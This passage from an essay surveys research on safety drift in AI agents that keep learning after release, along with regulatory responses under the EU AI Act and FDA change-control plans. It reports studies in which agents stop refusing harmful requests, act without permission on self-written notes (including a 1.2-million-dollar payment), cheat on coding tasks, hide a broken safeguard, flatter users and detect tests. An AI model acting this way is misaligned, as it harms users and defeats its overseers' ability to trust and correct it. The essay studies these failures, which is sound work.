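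Another proposal is to require detailed logs of what the model learned after release, so that investigators can trace a change in behaviour. The essay also suggests keeping safety behaviour in a stable part of the system and letting only the other part learn. Current models aren't divided this way, because the same weights hold both their skills and their safety training. Chan asks whether elastic weight consolidation could protect a model's core values. In Coursey and colleagues' tests, that method made a robot arm safer but left most of its tasks unfinished. A separate safety classifier is easier to build, and the chatbot's learning cannot overwrite it, though new slang can still get past it.

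The last proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators would watch a model's behaviour throughout its life instead of approving it once. Repeating a full set of behavioural tests after each update would be expensive, so the essay suggests that interpretability research could offer a cheaper check. If researchers had identified the internal features that produce refusals, they could check after each update that those features were still there. The essay says that mature methods for tracking features through learning do not exist. A developer would also have to know that the list of features was complete.

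Chan also suggests checking that a model behaves consistently when the right answer may change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, whatever the current laws are. A developer could similarly check that a chatbot responds the same way to a dangerous request in English and Hindi. This would detect a refusal that had weakened in one language, but not one that had weakened equally in both.

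### Do frontier models learn after release?

The essay acknowledged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, and its author thought this was still some way off. A month earlier, Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

The weights of general-purpose models still appear to stay fixed between releases. In its 2026 research, OpenAI treats GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 as separate releases, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe changing weights after release as a research topic. Cursor came closer to continuous updating with its five-hour cycle, but it updated a specialised model in batches and ran tests between them.

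However, behaviour can also change between releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and in what people asked may explain part of this variation.

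Many assistants also keep memories between sessions. The essay sets memory aside because a developer can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Being able to delete memories is an advantage, but the developer first has to find the harmful one, which may look entirely innocent.

### Agents that drift through memory

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. The agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and summarised the strategies it had used. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before. It produced the harmful result for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%, so many of the requests it stopped refusing did not lead to a successful attack.

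Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, which recovered a little over a quarter of the loss.

In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earned high ratings. Each test used only ten queries, so the exact size of the drop in safety is uncertain, but a single conversation may make a recent test out of date.

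Shao and colleagues also found declines in safety that did not involve memory. Models that trained on coding tasks they had set themselves became steadily less safe over 200 steps, and later safety training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%. In another test, a program that searched for better ways to organise a coding agent's work reduced refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The resulting workflow produced three answers and selected the best, but the selection step favoured detailed answers, which can be more dangerous when the request is harmful.

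Memories make the prompt longer, which can itself change how a model behaves, so their content might not be the cause. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected memories from harmless web tasks and then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often each agent carried out the harmful requests.

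| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The memories' content therefore caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues explain that the memories describe how to complete tasks, not when to refuse them, and that retrieving more of them made GPT-4o less safe. But part of the effect came from improved competence. In a household simulation, 18% to 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe behaviour occurred mainly because the memories helped the agent format its output correctly. Without the memories, those agents may have failed at harmful tasks rather than refused them.

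Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Developers who add such memories would have to watch for both harm and failures on harmless tasks.

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They distinguish between a note that is too broad and an agent that applies a note too broadly. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the original conversation $H$ justifies a certain behaviour, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that the note $m$ covers. The note is too broad if

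$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus \mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

which means that it covers at least one situation the conversation did not. Suppose a user tidying old files tells an agent to go ahead without asking, and the agent writes "do not ask for confirmation". If one later task in 20 is a similar clean-up, an agent that follows the note exactly will act without permission in the other 19. In one simulated case, an agent with such a note sent payments of 1.2 million dollars to an unverified account.

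Each agent in the experiments completed a harmless conversation and wrote its own note. The researchers then loaded that note into a new session with a different kind of task.

| Source of the note | Later behaviour | Model | Without note | With note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No need to ask" during clean-ups | Risky coding action without checking | Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 81% |
| The same | The same | Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 49% |
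| Request for kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Complaint about lax feedback | Finds false flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
| Correct repair of outdated software tests | Cheats on an impossible coding task | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| The same | The same | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the study, hardly changed on the cheating test, but after notes about lax feedback it wrongly reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments. A company therefore could not assume that a more capable model would solve the problem.

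Agents skipped even safety checks that they could have run without interrupting anyone. An agent might reasonably think that a user who dislikes interruptions still dislikes them when the stakes are higher, but this cannot explain all the results.

Much of the harm came from writing the note. After the test repairs, Sonnet 5 hid a broken safeguard in 82% of cases when it had its own notes, and in under 1% when it had the full record of the same sessions. Keeping the original conversation would not fully solve the problem, because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of the high-stakes tasks when given full records.

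Liang and colleagues designed these scenarios to provoke failures and loaded every note automatically. A real product might never retrieve a note about file clean-ups during a payment. None of these memory studies used real customers. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also tests agents on a constructed mix of correct and misleading memories.

### Could an agent's goals change?

The agents in these experiments acquired bad habits. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, discusses whether learning after release could also change an agent's goals. The third essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes several ways this could happen.

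The most straightforward way a model can keep changing is by training on the job. A developer can choose training tasks that discourage dishonesty, but has less control over the tasks an agent is given at work. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and an agent that learns from similar incentives might too.

An agent might also revise its goals by thinking about them. If being helpful conflicts with being honest, it may decide that one always comes first. Until recently, such a conclusion disappeared when the chat ended, but an agent with a memory can save it and act on it later. If many copies of the agent share a memory, the conclusion can spread to all of them. According to the essay, goals that motivate an agent to influence its future copies will probably spread most easily.

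Liang and colleagues' experiments offer modest support for the idea that goals can broaden. When users asked agents to prioritise speed on one task, only 32 of 575 notes limited the goal to that task. The rest left out that limit because of careless summarising, and none of these experiments shows an agent reaching a new moral outlook by reasoning.

The essay's more immediate concern is that developers will no longer control the last stage of training. Today they can finish training with safety exercises and then test the result. If an agent keeps learning after that, its latest training data will come from users. It could also learn dangerous material that the developer had removed from its original training data.

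Subramani and colleagues favour limited updates in plain text, which people and monitoring programs can read. They also see possible benefits, such as quickly correcting a newly discovered fault. But text files are easy to copy, so an agent could reproduce its learned personality without stealing the model's weights.

One reader objected that the essay left out wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal. According to the reply, wireheading deserved a mention but was less central, because a model could do it during ordinary training and a learning agent need not have access to its reward mechanism. The reader also suggested that an agent's choice of what to remember might reveal its values better than its answers do. That suggestion calls for caution, because Liang and colleagues found that ratings of how broad a note was did not consistently predict how unsafely the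 agent would act.

### Tests made from recent conversations

Tests can become outdated because users change, even if the model does not. They can also become too easy. OpenAI introduced a harder set of prompts after its models began to score near the maximum on its standard safety tests. It built the new set around cases that earlier models handled badly, so scores on it do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

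OpenAI estimates this by replaying recent conversations and having the unreleased model write one new reply to each. According to Williams and colleagues, another model grades these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, the prediction might be 15 or 6.7.

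Williams and colleagues compared replayed conversations with the harder prompts on kinds of forbidden content whose rates later changed by at least half. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the harder prompts did so in seven. However, a developer does not know before release which rates will change that much. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

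Its clearest advantage is that it can reveal problems nobody has written a test for. GPT-5.1 repeatedly used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. A test that Williams and colleagues ran afterwards indicated that the audit would have found this before release. Replaying conversations would also have tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on the kind of personal conversation where flattery does most harm, although the audit or a grader would still have had to recognise the flattery.

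These tests are also harder for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from traditional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would therefore be more likely to show its usual behaviour in replayed conversations.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was again about the calculator habit. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because the test environment did not accurately reproduce the live one. With a perfect environment, changes in what users asked would have thrown predictions off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. This suggests ordinary drift is manageable over a few months, but none of these releases involved a sudden change in what the model could do. Williams and colleagues advise using the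 most recent conversations available.

The method cannot reliably detect rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it. The ChatGPT study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Because the new model writes only one reply per conversation, the test cannot show how it would behave after weeks of writing notes for itself.

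Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that developers test for that situation by letting copies of a system accumulate different experiences in simulation. Developers would measure how often the copies behaved unsafely and use the results to forecast how a deployed copy will behave. Subramani and colleagues doubt that a simulation could easily reproduce the chains of cause and effect in months of real memories. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using a reasoning model to look for unknown failures after release by examining how users respond. This can find problems that no simulation anticipated, but the model has little evidence of mistakes that users have not noticed.

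### Approving changes in advance

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, points out that some AI rules treat a model as a finished product. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, for example, identify the models that need stricter rules by the computing power used to train them. If a model can gain abilities through use, the computing power measured before its release becomes a poorer guide to what it can do.

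The AI Act's provisions for systems that continue to learn apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A recruitment tool would create such a loop if it gave older applicants low scores and then retrained on records of who was hired.

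Article 43 requires the provider of a high-risk system to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, in many cases through an internal assessment. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. The recruitment tool's maker could therefore retrain it every month without a new assessment each time, provided those documents set out the retraining and how the tool's performance may change. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies.

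Under the Act's original 2024 text, these requirements apply from 2 August 2026 to systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the current deadlines may differ from those in the 2024 text.

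A general chatbot or coding agent may fall outside all three articles, because high-risk status depends mainly on what a system is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, but not everyday conversation or programming. A company that adapts a chatbot to screen job applicants could bring it under those articles and become responsible for it as the provider.

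Separate duties apply to developers of the model underneath the chatbot. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026. The duties include no equivalent of Article 43's list of planned changes, because general-purpose models do not need an Article 43 assessment. The Act does not define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers an agent that rewrites its notes but keeps the same weights.

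The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed version of the same idea. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

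The maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan would specify where the new images come from, how experts label them, and how many fractures the retrained program must detect before the maker can release it to hospitals under the plan. Giving the program a different purpose, such as finding tumours, would normally require a new application.

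In the US, the regulator reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas under the AI Act many providers assess their own plans. Both arrangements would suit a system like Alexa's old router, which chose from a known set of skills and had a measurable limit on each update. A plan for Cursor's coding agent could set out the data, the tests and the conditions for withdrawing a version, but the company would have to pass those tests every five hours. A plan for a general chatbot would be much harder to write, because people can't list all its uses or agree on a correct answer for each.

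Advance plans also assume that the manufacturer controls the changes. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually trains it to discriminate again. The agent caused the change without intending it, and probably knows far less than the developer about how to prevent it. Making the developer liable would put responsibility on the party with the most expertise, but the developer may no longer control the model. Closer monitoring of each customer's copy could help establish what happened, with some loss of privacy.

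Memory causes the same problem in products already in use. In Liang and colleagues' payment example, the user asked only for fewer interruptions during a clean-up, and the model itself wrote the overly broad note. A plan that listed only the developer's updates would not cover that note.
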